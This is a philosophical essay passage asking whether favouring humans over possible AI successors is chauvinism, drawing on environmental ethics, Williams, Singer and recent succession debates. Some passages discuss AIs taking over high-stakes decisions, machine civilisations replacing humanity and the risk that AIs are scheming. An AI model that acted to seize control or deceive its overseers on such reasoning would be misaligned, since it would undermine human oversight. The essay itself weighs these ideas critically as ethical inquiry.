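The study of children also complicates the evolutionary story. If people acquire the strong preference for humans as they grow up, it may come more from culture than from natural selection, and the critic would need to argue that the culture taught them badly. That may be true, but children also have to learn that slavery is wrong, so learning a view late is no evidence against it.

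## If all valuing starts from somewhere, does that answer the charge?

A defender of successor criteria can admit that they come from humans and deny that this is a fault. Someone who wants a successor to be conscious or kind is using human standards, but so is someone who wants it to be intelligent or cosmically ambitious. This is the starting-point reply. In full it runs like this:

1. Every judgement of value comes from some valuer, who relies on standards that he or she already has.
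2. The people who judge possible successors are human, and their standards come from human nature and human history.
3. So any successor criteria they propose will derive from human standards.
4. Nobody can avoid this, and nobody is at fault for what they can't avoid, so the charge of chauvinism is empty.

The dispute is about the last step, since the first three are close to truisms. Even someone who believes in moral truths that hold whatever we think of them has to use a human mind to look for them.

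### What the reply gets right

Successionists say that a more valuable species might take our place. In a May 2026 Vox article, Sigal Samuel asks to whom it would be more valuable. "Value isn't dispensed from some cosmic vantage point; it's always value to someone," she writes, and adds that we are valuable to ourselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view.

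The point works well against successionists who claim that the universe itself supports their view. Samuel reports that the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Even if this drive exists, it gives a reason to act only to someone who values where it leads. The universe also seems to be heading for a state in which every star has burnt out, and nobody feels obliged to help bring that about. Verdon does value more intelligent systems, but he values them from a human standpoint, just as Samuel judges from one.

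Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the reply a more detailed basis in a series of essays from 2008. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he assumes that a mind is a physical system. For any argument, we can describe one system that is convinced by it and another that takes in the same words and does something else. So no argument, about morality or anything else, could persuade every possible mind.

*Created Already In Motion* borrows a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too but still won't draw the conclusion. A rule of inference is useless to a mind that doesn't already act on such rules, and Yudkowsky thinks values work the same way. Nobody can argue a rock into caring about suffering, because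 nothing in a rock responds to arguments.

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky considers how people can justify their own standards, starting with a puzzle about evidence. We expect the future to resemble the past because it always has, but this reason assumes what it is meant to prove. He thinks we should examine our ways of thinking and correct whatever looks wrong, using the whole mind we have, including the parts under examination, because we have no other mind to use. He doesn't conclude from the circularity that one way of thinking is as good as another.

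If these essays are right, no criterion for judging successors could appeal to every possible mind, so it is unreasonable to call a criterion chauvinist merely because some alien mind wouldn't share it. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would reject both Yudkowsky's conscious beings who care about each other and Faggella's growing intelligence.

But this is far from enough to establish the last step. Yudkowsky doesn't use the essays to defend a preference for his own species, and he says he cares about minds that run on transistors. He also tells us to keep checking our standards, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing a criticism of them. Although we can't step outside our standards, we may still be able to find faults in them from inside.

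### Values held by humans and values about humans

Philosophers had much the same argument decades earlier about forests and whales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* defines environmental ethics as the study of our moral relationship to the environment and its nonhuman contents. The field began partly as a challenge to human-centred ethics, whose defenders answered that there was no alternative, since humans do the valuing.

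In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), Routley and Routley set out the reasoning behind this answer because, as far as they knew, nobody had stated its premises. The argument is that values depend on how valuers rank things, which depends on the valuers' interests. Since valuers are human, values depend on human interests, and it makes no sense to ask for an ethics that doesn't depend on them.

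The Routleys find several small problems that a defender can repair. Some valuers may not be human, some humans, such as newborn babies, don't yet value anything, and people sometimes prefer what they themselves consider less valuable. The serious mistake is the claim that valuers' rankings depend on their interests. The Routleys compare it to an old argument for egoism, which says that because I always act on my own desires, I always act in my own interest. But what I desire may be somebody else's good. A father who goes hungry to feed his daughter is acting on his own desire, and he isn't being selfish. In the same way, a ranking that humans make doesn't have to favour humans. The Routleys point to people who campaign against strip-mining and the killing of whales, although cheap fuel and plentiful whale meat would serve the humans now alive.

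The egoist can reply that the campaigner must get some satisfaction from knowing that the wilderness exists, even if she never expects to see it, so saving it was in her interest after all. Routley and Routley, adapting the philosopher Patrick Nowell-Smith's criticism of egoism, answer that this stretches "interest" to cover anything a person values. The premise is then true, but the conclusion amounts only to the claim that valuers' values depend on valuers' values. If "interest" keeps its ordinary meaning of benefit or advantage, the conclusion is substantive, but the premise is false.

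Samuel's phrase "value to someone" is ambiguous in a similar way. It could mean that someone has to do the valuing, which is plausible, but humans can value things that do them no good, including the happiness of minds that live after them. It could instead mean that anything valuable must benefit someone, but that someone could be a machine. If conscious machines cared about their own lives, those lives would be valuable to them, and they could answer us exactly as Samuel answers the successionists. The phrase does count against a future in which nothing could matter to anyone, so it supports a demand for consciousness far better than a demand for humans.

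Samuel doesn't want to keep humanity as it is. She thinks the successionists are right that humans won't look the same in a thousand or a million years, and she complains that classical humanism gives us no way to decide which changes to embrace. That is a good question, but "we're valuable to us" doesn't settle it either, because the dispute is partly about who "we" should become.

J. Baird Callicott, a founder of environmental ethics, gave this distinction its usual terms in the 1980s. A value is anthropogenic if it originates in human valuers, whatever it is about, and anthropocentric if it is about humans or puts them first. Callicott followed David Hume in thinking that a world without valuers would contain no value, but he thought we can value a species of whale for its own sake, and that this value is anthropogenic without being anthropocentric.

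*Reply to William Godfrey-Smith*, a response to a philosopher who wanted to extend rights to trees, soils and whole species, suggests that values might depend on valuers in the way that lies depend on liars. Yet most lies are about something other than the liar, and we can't work out what a lie is about from the fact that somebody told it. The response also accepts that one can deny that all values rest on human interests without giving rights to trees.

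The Routleys defend this middle ground by arguing that a person can value something intrinsically, for its own sake and not merely as a means, without supposing that its value would exist if nobody had ever valued anything. They therefore reject as a false choice the claim, made by some defenders of human-centred ethics, that values must either serve human interests or exist independently of all valuers, an idea those defenders considered mystical. The Routleys add that human-centred ethics needs intrinsic value too. If everything else is valuable because it serves human interests, something must make those interests worth serving. Either that is a further goal, which raises the same question, or human interests are valuable for their own sake. Someone who accepts one such value can't object in principle to a second, such as the happiness of a machine.

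All proposed successor criteria are therefore anthropogenic, but that doesn't determine which of them are anthropocentric. A membership criterion is clearly anthropocentric, whereas Yudkowsky's formula, which has the same human origin, would accept any number of minds that have nothing to do with us. The Routleys argue mainly against the strong view that only human interests count, but many opponents of succession hold the weaker view that humans count for more. The Routleys call this weaker view the Greater Value Thesis and regard it as chauvinism too. Their argument rules out defending it on the ground that humans do the valuing, but doesn't refute it.

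### The last man

Richard Routley's *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973) introduced a famous thought experiment in environmental ethics. The last human survivor of a global collapse sets about painlessly destroying every animal and plant he can. There are no other people for him to harm, and there never will be.

Routley thought the prevailing Western ethics implied that people may do as they like so long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man doesn't break this rule. If we still think he acts wrongly, then the rule is incomplete, and we value some things that will never again be useful to any human.

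One could object that we are still judging this world without humans from outside the story, with human minds. That is true, and the example is useful because it shows that we can make a human judgement that values a forest without requiring it to serve us. A better objection is that we may be condemning the man's character and not the loss of the trees, since wanton destruction looks ugly even when the thing destroyed has no value. We can test this by supposing that lightning, rather than the man, starts the fire that finishes off the forests. Many people would still think that something valuable had been lost, though probably fewer than would condemn the arsonist. People who care only about sentient beings may think that nothing valuable had been lost.

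A variant of the case replaces the forests with a civilisation of conscious machines that humans built. They have friendships, work they love and plans for next year. The dying last man switches them all off because a world without humans is of no value to humans. I suspect most people who accept that the machines are conscious would be more appalled by this than by the destruction of the forests. If so, we don't believe that value ends with humanity, and "valuable to us" is an incomplete account of our values.

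The example doesn't support replacing humans. Someone can think it monstrous to pull the lever and still think it was wrong, or reckless, to build the machines as humanity's heirs. The last man lives when humanity is already certain to end, so he never has to choose between humans and anyone else.

### Could a racist give the same reply?

If the starting-point reply excuses the preference for humans, it also excuses a segregationist's racism. He could say that every judgement comes from some valuer, and that because he is a white man who grew up among white people, any rule he proposes will inevitably reflect this, so the accusation of racism is empty. Few people would accept this defence, although its reasoning has the same form as the starting-point reply.

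Hayward (1997), in *Anthropocentrism*, makes the point with nearly the same example. A white man can't help seeing the world as a white man, but he can help being racist. A black woman may notice a racist attitude he has missed, and because she can specify what is wrong with it, he can correct it. Hayward treats speciesism the same way. A person who thinks angling is harmless because fish don't suffer can discover that they do, and then stop fishing.

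Defenders of human-centred ethics have sometimes tried to make the restriction true by definition. Routley and Routley quote a definition of a thing's value as its capacity to benefit "someone", where "someone" tacitly means a human. They compare this to a club that justifies its membership rules by reading them aloud. The same method could limit the "Moral Club" to white men. The chauvinist needs a feature that all properly functioning humans have, that no non-human has, and that explains why those without it should count only as tools. The Routleys ask, for example, why the test should be reasoning rather than mixing concrete. They consider some thirty candidates, from using tools to feeling shame, and find none that meets all three conditions.

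One item on their list is "the ability to use and learn English", which they reject because some humans lack it and because it justifies nothing. They don't object that non-humans also have it, and in 1979 none did. AI systems now write English better than many people, whether or not they understand it. Someone who bases humanity's standing on a skill that only humans happen to have may have to switch to another skill when machines acquire it.

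A defender can object that the racist's position is different. There is no distinctively white way of valuing things, since people of every race feel pain, love their children and resent betrayal. Our species, by contrast, has shaped the faculties with which we value anything at all, and a mind without those faculties might share none of our concerns. This difference is real, and it makes the first three steps of the reply far more plausible for species than for race. But it concerns where our values come from and doesn't show that those values put humans first, just as the depth of a father's love for his daughter doesn't show that he loves her for his own sake.

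Even if every criticism of human values must itself come from human values, a critic can appeal to one of those values against another. Most people already think it is wrong to treat two cases differently when there is no relevant difference between them, and they apply this to race, sex and caste. Singer relied on that conviction when he asked his readers to extend it to animals. A critic of the criteria for AI successors can likewise argue, without claiming a standpoint outside human values, that those criteria break a rule their defenders accept.

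Understood this way, the charge fully survives the starting-point reply, but it has force only against people who accept the rule. Someone who sincerely believed that only humans matter, and followed that belief wherever it led, might never contradict himself. Yudkowsky's essays explain why no argument is guaranteed to persuade him. A sufficiently consistent racist would be just as hard to persuade, and we don't conclude from this that his racism is acceptable.

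We also have to weigh the rule against other things people believe. In the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, most participants saved a human over a being with an equal or better mind. This could mean that people break their own rule, or that they consider shared species a relevant difference. To decide between these convictions, we have to ask which one we still hold after seeing what it implies, for instance in the case of the last man's lever, rather than just declare one of them a prejudice. We may well decide to revise both.

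Hayward thinks that some human reference will remain however far the revision goes. To call a distinction arbitrary, we need a benchmark, and that benchmark comes from features we recognise in our own case. We know that pain matters because we have felt it, and can then ask whether a fish or a machine feels it. If someone declared a feature of the non-human world morally valuable, but it had no connection with anything humans have ever valued, we would have no idea what to do about it. Hayward insists that starting with human benchmarks isn't chauvinism. A person who does so may find that consistency requires him to put a non-human's vital interest above a trivial interest of his own. A human chauvinist would never accept that result, and changes his conditions for moral consideration when new evidence shows that other beings meet them.

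This partly defends resemblance criteria, since we couldn't apply a criterion that had nothing to do with human experience. The defence is only partial because so little resemblance is needed. A successor that could suffer and be glad would have enough in common with us for Hayward's benchmarks to apply, even if it didn't enjoy music. And if some strange mind had a good of its own that we couldn't recognise at all, we wouldn't know what it was worth, so we wouldn't be entitled to assume it was worth nothing.

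### If there are moral truths to discover

The answer changes if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or wants, as claims about planets are. We would still have to begin with human standards, but those standards could be mistaken even if they were all consistent with one another. We might still be able to discover such mistakes, just as humans once believed that the Earth was at the centre of the universe and later found out, still using human minds, that they were wrong.

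A realist can therefore charge us with chauvinism by a standard independent of our values. Our criteria might all fit together and still overrate creatures like us. But realism leaves open which claims about value are true. It might be true that a successor without consciousness is worthless, or even that people ought to put their own kind first, so Faggella's criteria could turn out to be false as easily as Samuel's.

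If AI systems were better than us at finding such truths, that could be a reason to let them decide. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post he wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He wants humans eventually to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that study moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. He thinks these AIs should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise pursue a reasonable compromise among human values. The AIs would take over control from humans without replacing them. In one version, humans would keep the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the cosmos.

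His case depends heavily on how much he thinks we could lose through moral error. He guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable values would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the correct values. He also guesses that a world not guided by any moral view would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, and so less than one per cent of the value of the best world. One reason for these low estimates is that experts disagree about which populations are best. If more total happiness is always better, the ideal future might contain a vast number of lives that are barely worth living. If a life must reach some minimum quality before it improves the world, that future could be worse than an empty one. He doubts that humans would settle such questions, or that they would obey if an AI settled them. Past societies made terrible moral mistakes, and he finds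 it suspicious to suppose that ours is the first to avoid them.

These figures are guesses, as he says. They also depend on the assumption that the best futures are worth enormously more than merely good ones, which anyone who cares mainly about existing people will deny.

Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't assume that clever AIs will be good without strong evidence that they aren't scheming and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. He is right to want this evidence, because if Yudkowsky is correct about possible minds, one of them could know every moral truth and be no more moved by it than we are by the number of grains of sand on a beach. So even if moral realism gave us a standard for judging successors, they might not meet it.

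It is also hard to tell whether an AI is good at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we survey professional philosophers and design benchmarks, and that once an AI has shown enough aptitude, we ask it whether there are moral truths. He compares human control over such an AI to giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. We know Carlsen is better because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In ethics, the surveyed philosophers would be using their own judgement, and an AI that had discovered something alien to human thought might fail the test for that reason. So even a search for moral truths beyond human thought has to start from human judgement. If all inquiry works like this, as Yudkowsky thinks, that is no objection, but handing the decision to an AI still doesn't remove human standards from the process.

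Someone might not want the AI's answer. Philosophers distinguish caring about what is good *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be good, from caring about it *de re*, meaning particular things that are in fact good, such as one's children or a forest. A person who loves humanity *de re* may be unmoved to hear that the moral truth favors something else. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we have reason to do what we would want to do if we knew more and reflected better. For example, if your drink is poisoned, you have a reason to put it down even if you don't know about the poison, because you would refuse the drink if you knew.

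The comparison helps him less than he thinks, because the drinker wants to live, and the information about the poison serves a desire he already has. But moral reflection might replace the desire itself, and a person who loves humanity can reasonably ask why he should defer to the preferences of someone who no longer does. If moral realism is true, the answer is that he is wrong about what deserves his love, but if it isn't, the answer is much less clear.

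In that case, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to decide as a kind of parliament would. If half of humanity would, after ideal reflection, accept one view about populations, 30 per cent another and 20 per cent a third, those views would get seats in the same proportions. He approves of a similar sequence in the document Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow a true, universal ethics if there is one, and otherwise whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into. The fallback is openly based on human views. A critic could well ask why only humans get seats, when Bentham's Bulldog himself expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital and wants them to have political rights.

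### When we can't judge the future at all

Hayward thought that we can give no meaningful moral consideration to things that have nothing in common with us. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar argument in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, a 2022 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that the further a civilisation departs from ordinary humans, the less certain our moral judgements about it become, until they no longer apply. He thinks we can say nothing interesting about what murder would mean to a single mind that covered a planet, or to a digital person with unlimited copies, just as Wittgenstein thought that we couldn't understand a lion if it talked. Hoel concludes that humanity should make it a central aim to remain human.

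Hoel proposes the "Shakespeare Test" to decide what counts as human. A future civilisation passes if it still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's plays and can still appreciate them. If lovers, enemies, parents and children had changed so much that the plays meant nothing to anyone, he would consider it a horror, like finding that the baby in the crib had turned overnight into some indescribable creature.

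But if our ethics didn't apply to inhuman futures, we would have to say we don't know whether they would be horrors. Yet Hoel judges several of them with great confidence. He condemns a world of clever but unconscious machines because consciousness would have disappeared, and a merged global mind because it might absorb billions of separate lives. Both worries are sensible, and they show that we can apply our moral standards to civilisations that would fail the Shakespeare Test.

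Hoel's second argument, which doesn't depend on ignorance, is that humanness is a moral quality in its own right, separate from happiness. He supports this with the people in *Brave New World*, who are drugged and content but cut off from human relationships. The novel shows that pleasure isn't enough, but not that what is missing has to be human, since friendship between two machines might supply it. Hoel adds that we rightly feel more for a suffering primate than for a suffering octopus because the primate's way of life is closer to ours. This is the preference that critics call chauvinist, and his only reason for it is closeness to us. An octopus capable of the same reasoning could use it to favor octopuses over humans.

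A more cautious version of his first argument is stronger. We know that human life contains a great deal of value. If we can't tell whether a radically different future would contain any, and couldn't reverse the change, it is reasonable not to take the risk. This doesn't assume that humans are superior, since a flourishing civilisation of machines would have the same reason not to hand its world to something it couldn't understand.

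The philosopher David Roden, in *Posthuman Life* (2014), shares much of Hoel's premise but draws a different conclusion. He defines posthumans as beings that descend from us, or from our technology, and have become independent of human society. None exist yet, so he thinks we can't work out what they would be like, and some might be too strange for us to interpret at all. He doesn't see this as a reason to stay human. In his view, we may have to make posthumans or become them to find out what their lives are worth.

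Under his proposal, someone who became posthuman to judge posthuman life would judge it by new standards, and the people who stayed behind might not understand the verdict, let alone have reason to trust it. Making posthumans and watching them avoids this problem, but if they were as strange as Roden thinks they could be, we might learn little from watching. The experiment could also end with nobody left to compare the two kinds of life.

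Our ignorance alone doesn't show that either man is right. Hoel is more afraid of losing something he knows to be good, and Roden is more interested in finding out what else there might be. Which attitude is wiser depends a good deal on whether we could undo the experiment. A few volunteers with unusual implants could teach us something at little risk to anyone else, but we could not easily take back control of the Earth from a machine civilisation.

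## May humans simply favour their own kind?

Some opponents of succession argue that people may favour a human future because it is ours, as parents favour their children, whether or not it would be better than a machine one. Philosophers call this partiality, which means giving extra weight to some beings because of one's relation to them. If partiality towards our species is legitimate, it could justify even a membership criterion, the kind most open to the charge of chauvinism.

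### Williams and the human prejudice

The best-known defence of favouring humans is Bernard Williams's 2002 lecture *The Human Prejudice*, which starts with the idea of cosmic importance. In the Renaissance, almost everyone in Europe thought that humans had a definite rank in the scheme of things, either as the most perfect of creatures or as wretched sinners whose fall deeply concerned God. Williams thinks that a modern person who concludes from the size of the galaxy that human life is insignificant makes the same mistake, because they believe we have failed a test of cosmic significance when no such test exists. In his view, our activities can matter only from some particular point of view, and ours is the human one.

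A person who puts humans first may mean only that humans are more important to us, not that they are more important absolutely. Critics answer that this leaves the preference without a reason, and that a racist also says "he's one of us". Williams replies that racism and sexism work differently from a preference for humans. Racists and sexists seldom offered race or sex alone as a reason. At first they discriminated without explaining themselves, and when someone demanded an explanation, they invented one, such as the supposed intellectual weakness of women or black people. "It's a human being" doesn't depend on invented facts. For example, if we hear that there are people inside a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are.

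Williams admits that this difference doesn't refute the charge of prejudice, since a critic could say it shows how deep the prejudice goes. He therefore examines the critics' alternative. Singer holds that killing a person is especially serious because of properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those properties should matter morally when being human does not. If they matter because we care about them, we care about humanity as well. If they matter because a world containing them is simply better, the argument again relies on cosmic importance.

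Singer, as a utilitarian, would say that suffering is what ultimately matters. Utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer who knows of all the suffering in the world and weighs every creature's suffering equally. Williams thinks that taking in all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide his actions would annihilate the planet if he could. He wants us to extend our sympathy to animals, but as part of a humane outlook and not because some authority outside human life orders us to.

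Williams also points out that animals can't answer back. A white man who thinks that the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, but with animals there is no other question to ask. This part of the defence does little to justify favouring humans over AI, because a machine civilisation able to run the future could presumably argue its own case. Williams says that if intelligent aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

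Williams imagines several sorts of alien. Some are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms, and they would like to live rather closely with us. Others are reasonably good-looking, extremely benevolent and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. Experience has taught them that too much pride in one's species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our other peculiarities as necessary. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters appealing to loyalty to their species. He thinks we already use this concept whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human, and that we never need to spell it out because no other creature on Earth could apply it to its own species.

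Williams argues that collaborators who rely on principles any rational being could share may not be able to stop at surrendering their peculiarities. The aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, might conclude that humans are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes us. A collaborator who balked at removing humans could not be sure that his reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

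Some successionists propose something close to this, with machines in place of aliens. Shiller wants us to make way peacefully for artificial beings who would have better lives than ours. Williams's resister can refuse without disputing Shiller's claims about how good those lives would be.

### "I'm on the side that does what is right"

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), a defence of Williams, quotes Singer's 2009 answer to the question: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever see no alternative to removing our species. But if there were none, he says, we should reject the instinct to back our species, just as we should the instinct to back our tribe.

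Grau admires the candour. He is harder on the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who also criticised Williams but allowed humans to resist out of self-interest. That doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether someone who believes in universal principles could justify resistance morally.

Singer's answer assumes that loyalty to one's species is no part of what is right. Williams thinks it can be, so the answer doesn't refute him. But Williams's question also assumes a disputed point, because it implies that a human who sides with the aliens has let somebody down. A segregationist might put the same question to a white neighbour who had joined a civil rights march, and the neighbour would owe him no loyalty. Williams sees some of this danger, since he compares the resisters to Basque separatists and mentions the lies and violence that often go with such loyalties. He also observes that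 critically minded people tend to distrust group loyalty in dominant groups and to approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. If they are right, human solidarity may be more suspect while we own the machines than it would be if the machines ruled us.

The two sides also disagree about the ideal observer. Singer and Savulescu object that Williams's observer notices only suffering, while most utilitarians count happiness too. Singer says only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who noticed both to want the planet destroyed. Grau replies that any observer remotely like us would be in torment, whatever joys he also noticed. He cites Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who wouldn't agree to build a happy world on the torture of one child. Grau's reply shows that nobody could live as an ideal observer, but utilitarians need the observer only as a device for weighing interests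 fairly, much as a judge can compare two people's injuries without feeling either.

*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, makes a simpler objection. The judgement that humans are not more important can come from a human point of view, just as the opposite judgement can. This seems right, because a critic of one human value can appeal to another, as Singer did. Grau more or less grants the point. He thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience but not humanity as such, and can only tell her that her values rest on no firmer foundation than his own.

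The philosopher Cora Diamond believes that critics including Singer and Jeff McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay. She connects it with his wider criticism of moral theory, meaning the attempt to find general principles with the authority to approve some of our ethical ideas and reject others. On her reading, Williams denies that we need to check each individual against a list of criteria at all, so he isn't offering species membership as a better criterion than sentience. Diamond had earlier pointed out that we don't eat our dead, although a corpse can neither suffer nor reason. Grau uses her example to show that many of our practices honour humanity itself rather than the abilities that usually come with it.

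This reading challenges generous successor criteria as well as strict ones. A mother has no list of qualities that would make her exchange her son for another boy. If loyalty to humanity works the same way, anyone who sets conditions for our replacement is already treating humanity as filling a role that a better candidate might take over. But many people find some successors tolerable and others horrifying, and the loyalty Williams describes can't explain that difference.

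### Is species the right sort of relation?

The comparison with family has a weakness that Singer pointed out in a 2003 article in The New York Review of Books. He says the only argument he has met that looks like a defence of speciesism itself is that we have special obligations to our species, as parents have to their children. He replies that race lies between the family and the species. If the argument works for family and species, it should also justify favouring one's own race, and hardly anyone wants that result.

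McMahan reaches a similar view in *The ethics of killing* by asking what members of a species share. He allows that if the bare biological link between parent and child has some moral significance, membership in the same species may have some too, but it would be minimal and could hardly exceed that of belonging to the same race. He compares partiality towards humans with nationalism, which moves the members of a nation to do a great deal for one another but often draws its strength from an idealised contrast with outsiders. He suspects that this partiality has made us less sensitive to the lives of other sentient beings, and concludes that its good effects are "greatly outweighed by the bad" (McMahan, 2003). He has the treatment of animals in mind, and whether the same holds for artificial minds would depend on how people came to treat them.

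The political theorist Patrick Deneen raised the same worry when Williams gave his lecture. In *Finding humanity in movie aliens*, Deneen (2002) agrees that the human prejudice has done some good, for example by promoting human rights, but fears that it may be inseparable from worse prejudices, such as the belief that the universe is a resource for our benefit.

A defender can answer McMahan and Singer by saying that family loyalty depends more on a shared life than on biology. Parents love their adopted children, and few people feel much for a biological cousin they have never heard of. Humans of any race can learn one another's languages, raise families together and build on one another's discoveries. That gives the defender a reason to favour humans that he doesn't have for favouring his own race. But if loyalty depends on a shared life, it doesn't depend strictly on species, and machines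 might come to share in that life.

Savulescu imagines us discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects that we wouldn't be much bothered, and infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that the example shows only that the biologist's concept of a species doesn't matter. The everyday concept of a human being is older than genetics and depends on how we live with one another, so our silicon neighbours would still fall under it. This is a good defence of Williams, but anyone who uses it against AI has to accept that being made of silicon doesn't stop a being from counting as one of us. The neighbours qualify because we have lived among them for years. Whether an AI system could qualify would depend on its history with us and on what it was like, and most of the successors that people fear would fall far short on both.

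In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2016) doubts that Singer ever showed speciesism to be a mere prejudice, though Kagan had long found the charge compelling. Singer draws his own moral line at sentience. If asked why only beings with feelings should count, he must at some point rely on a conviction that simply seems right to him, as the speciesist does. Kagan therefore thinks Singer needs some further objection to the speciesist's conviction before he can dismiss it as prejudice.

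Kagan also argues that most of us aren't speciesists. Superman comes from Krypton, but few people would say his pain counts for less than a human's. Kagan thinks we care whether someone is a person, meaning a rational and self-aware being, or could have been one. He calls this view modal personism ("modal" because it concerns what is possible). It would explain why people rank a human with a severe cognitive disability above an animal of equal ability, since the human could have been a person and the animal could not. Kagan isn't confident that the view is defensible and says only that it is worth considering. The rescue experiments by Caviola and colleagues count against his claim about what most people think, although some participants may have acted out of loyalty rather than because they ranked the extraterrestrials' interests lower.

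DeGrazia objects to modal personism with an analogy from American football. A kicker who misses a field goal might have made it, but this earns his team no points. DeGrazia also asks us to consider two impaired infants, only one of whom might have been a person, and doubts that this difference should affect how much each of them counts. McMahan's reply, *On ‘Modal Personism’* (2015), depends on a view of personal identity. A person can survive a brain injury that leaves her severely impaired, but it doesn't follow that a person could have come into existence in an organism that never had the genes for a brain capable of a person's mental life. If such a human could not have been a person, modal personism fails to protect some of the humans it seemed designed to protect. McMahan admits that this view of identity is controversial. Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, maintains that Kagan misconstrued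 his argument.

This dispute matters less to the question of succession than it might seem. If Kagan is right, humans have a higher status than animals, but a rational, self-aware AI would be a person, like Superman, with a status at least equal to ours. So anyone who prefers humanity to a civilisation of such AIs must base that preference on our relation to humanity rather than on status.

### "A preference toward my own kind"

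Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, defends favouring one's own kind in her online essay *Why I Am Not a Successionist*. She says that successionists often ask her why valuable beings must be "biological meat-humans." She agrees that defining value that way would be hard to justify, but says it isn't her reason. She prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would never choose to kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She could understand someone taking comfort in the survival of AI if humanity's end were certain, but she rejects the demand that we choose that end and be glad of it.

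She would accept humans improving slowly if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as happened when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept a vastly faster version of the slow change, in which her family lived on as perfect digital copies and evolved inside a computer. But every generation would have to really live its life, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they may produce.

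The examples show that her preference depends more on descent and consent than on biology. They also open her view to several objections, which readers raised in the discussion under her essay.

Panickssery described her preference as hardwired. One reader replied that he too had a hardwired preference, for defeating and hurting people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. A person can have an innate drive without endorsing it. A second reader called this a bad analogy, because aggression undermines our other aims today, whereas we can keep a love of our own kind without undermining them. The first reader answered that such a love does conflict with his other aims, because he also wants more happiness and more variety of thought in the world, and a future with room only for humans could sacrifice both.

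The objector is right, but Panickssery's case doesn't really depend on the biology. Most people who love their children have considered the matter, if only briefly, and would not take a pill that made them impartial. If people feel the same about humanity after learning where the feeling comes from and what it could cost, they have taken the second step. Only some people will. The objector himself said he would consider a successor only if he had met it and it gave him the sort of joy he feels when he watches a child learn. By then he would be attached to the successor as well.

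Another reader asked whether Panickssery defines her "kind" by DNA, a shared culture or an unbroken chain of descent. He asked whether she would mind if her grandchildren adopted a child who was genetically very distant, or a clever and friendly alien. He said that anyone who is content for her grandchildren to replace her is already a successionist of a sort, and that the only remaining disagreement is about which successors are acceptable. Someone replied that by this reasoning a person who can't define goodness, and would be harsh to evil people, must be in favour of bad things. The reply is fair, because a concept with vague boundaries can still have clear cases, and the llamas are one. But the reader's question raises a real difficulty, because over a long enough time small changes could produce descendants as unlike us in body and mind as any AI, and Panickssery would have to count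 them as hers.

Her requirement that each generation endorse the next may not prevent this. One reader wrote that he had changed so much since 2010 that his younger self would have been horrified. He fought the changes for months, but now approves of them completely. Endorsement after the fact is easy to get, since the people giving it already have the new values. Requiring endorsement in advance would be a better safeguard, but it would also have blocked changes that people were later glad of, including some of his.

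### Are AIs our descendants?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the family analogy favours AI. The idea that machines could be our offspring goes back at least to Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Hanson argues that people design AIs, train them on human culture and give them work in a human economy, so AIs inherit a great deal from us, though not through genes. He expects their values to end up unlike ours, but he expects the same of our biological descendants. Many of our ancestors would be appalled by how we live, and such change is likely to continue. Hanson therefore sees much of the fear of AI as a fear of the future in general, combined with bias against a group that strikes us as "other".

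This is a serious challenge to anyone who relies on loyalty. A person who claims to favour her descendants has to explain why descent through DNA counts and descent through culture doesn't, even though she would count an adopted child who shares her stories and jokes but none of her recent ancestors.

Descent alone doesn't settle whether humans may favour their own kind, however. Parents usually mean to love their child, who needs them, and they spend years getting to know it. A company that trains a model to write software may owe the model something, but the model is only loosely its "child". Even a real child has no right to force its parents out of their home. People accept that their children will outlive them because everyone must die anyway and children normally don't force them aside before then, so descent wouldn't excuse a successor that took over by force.

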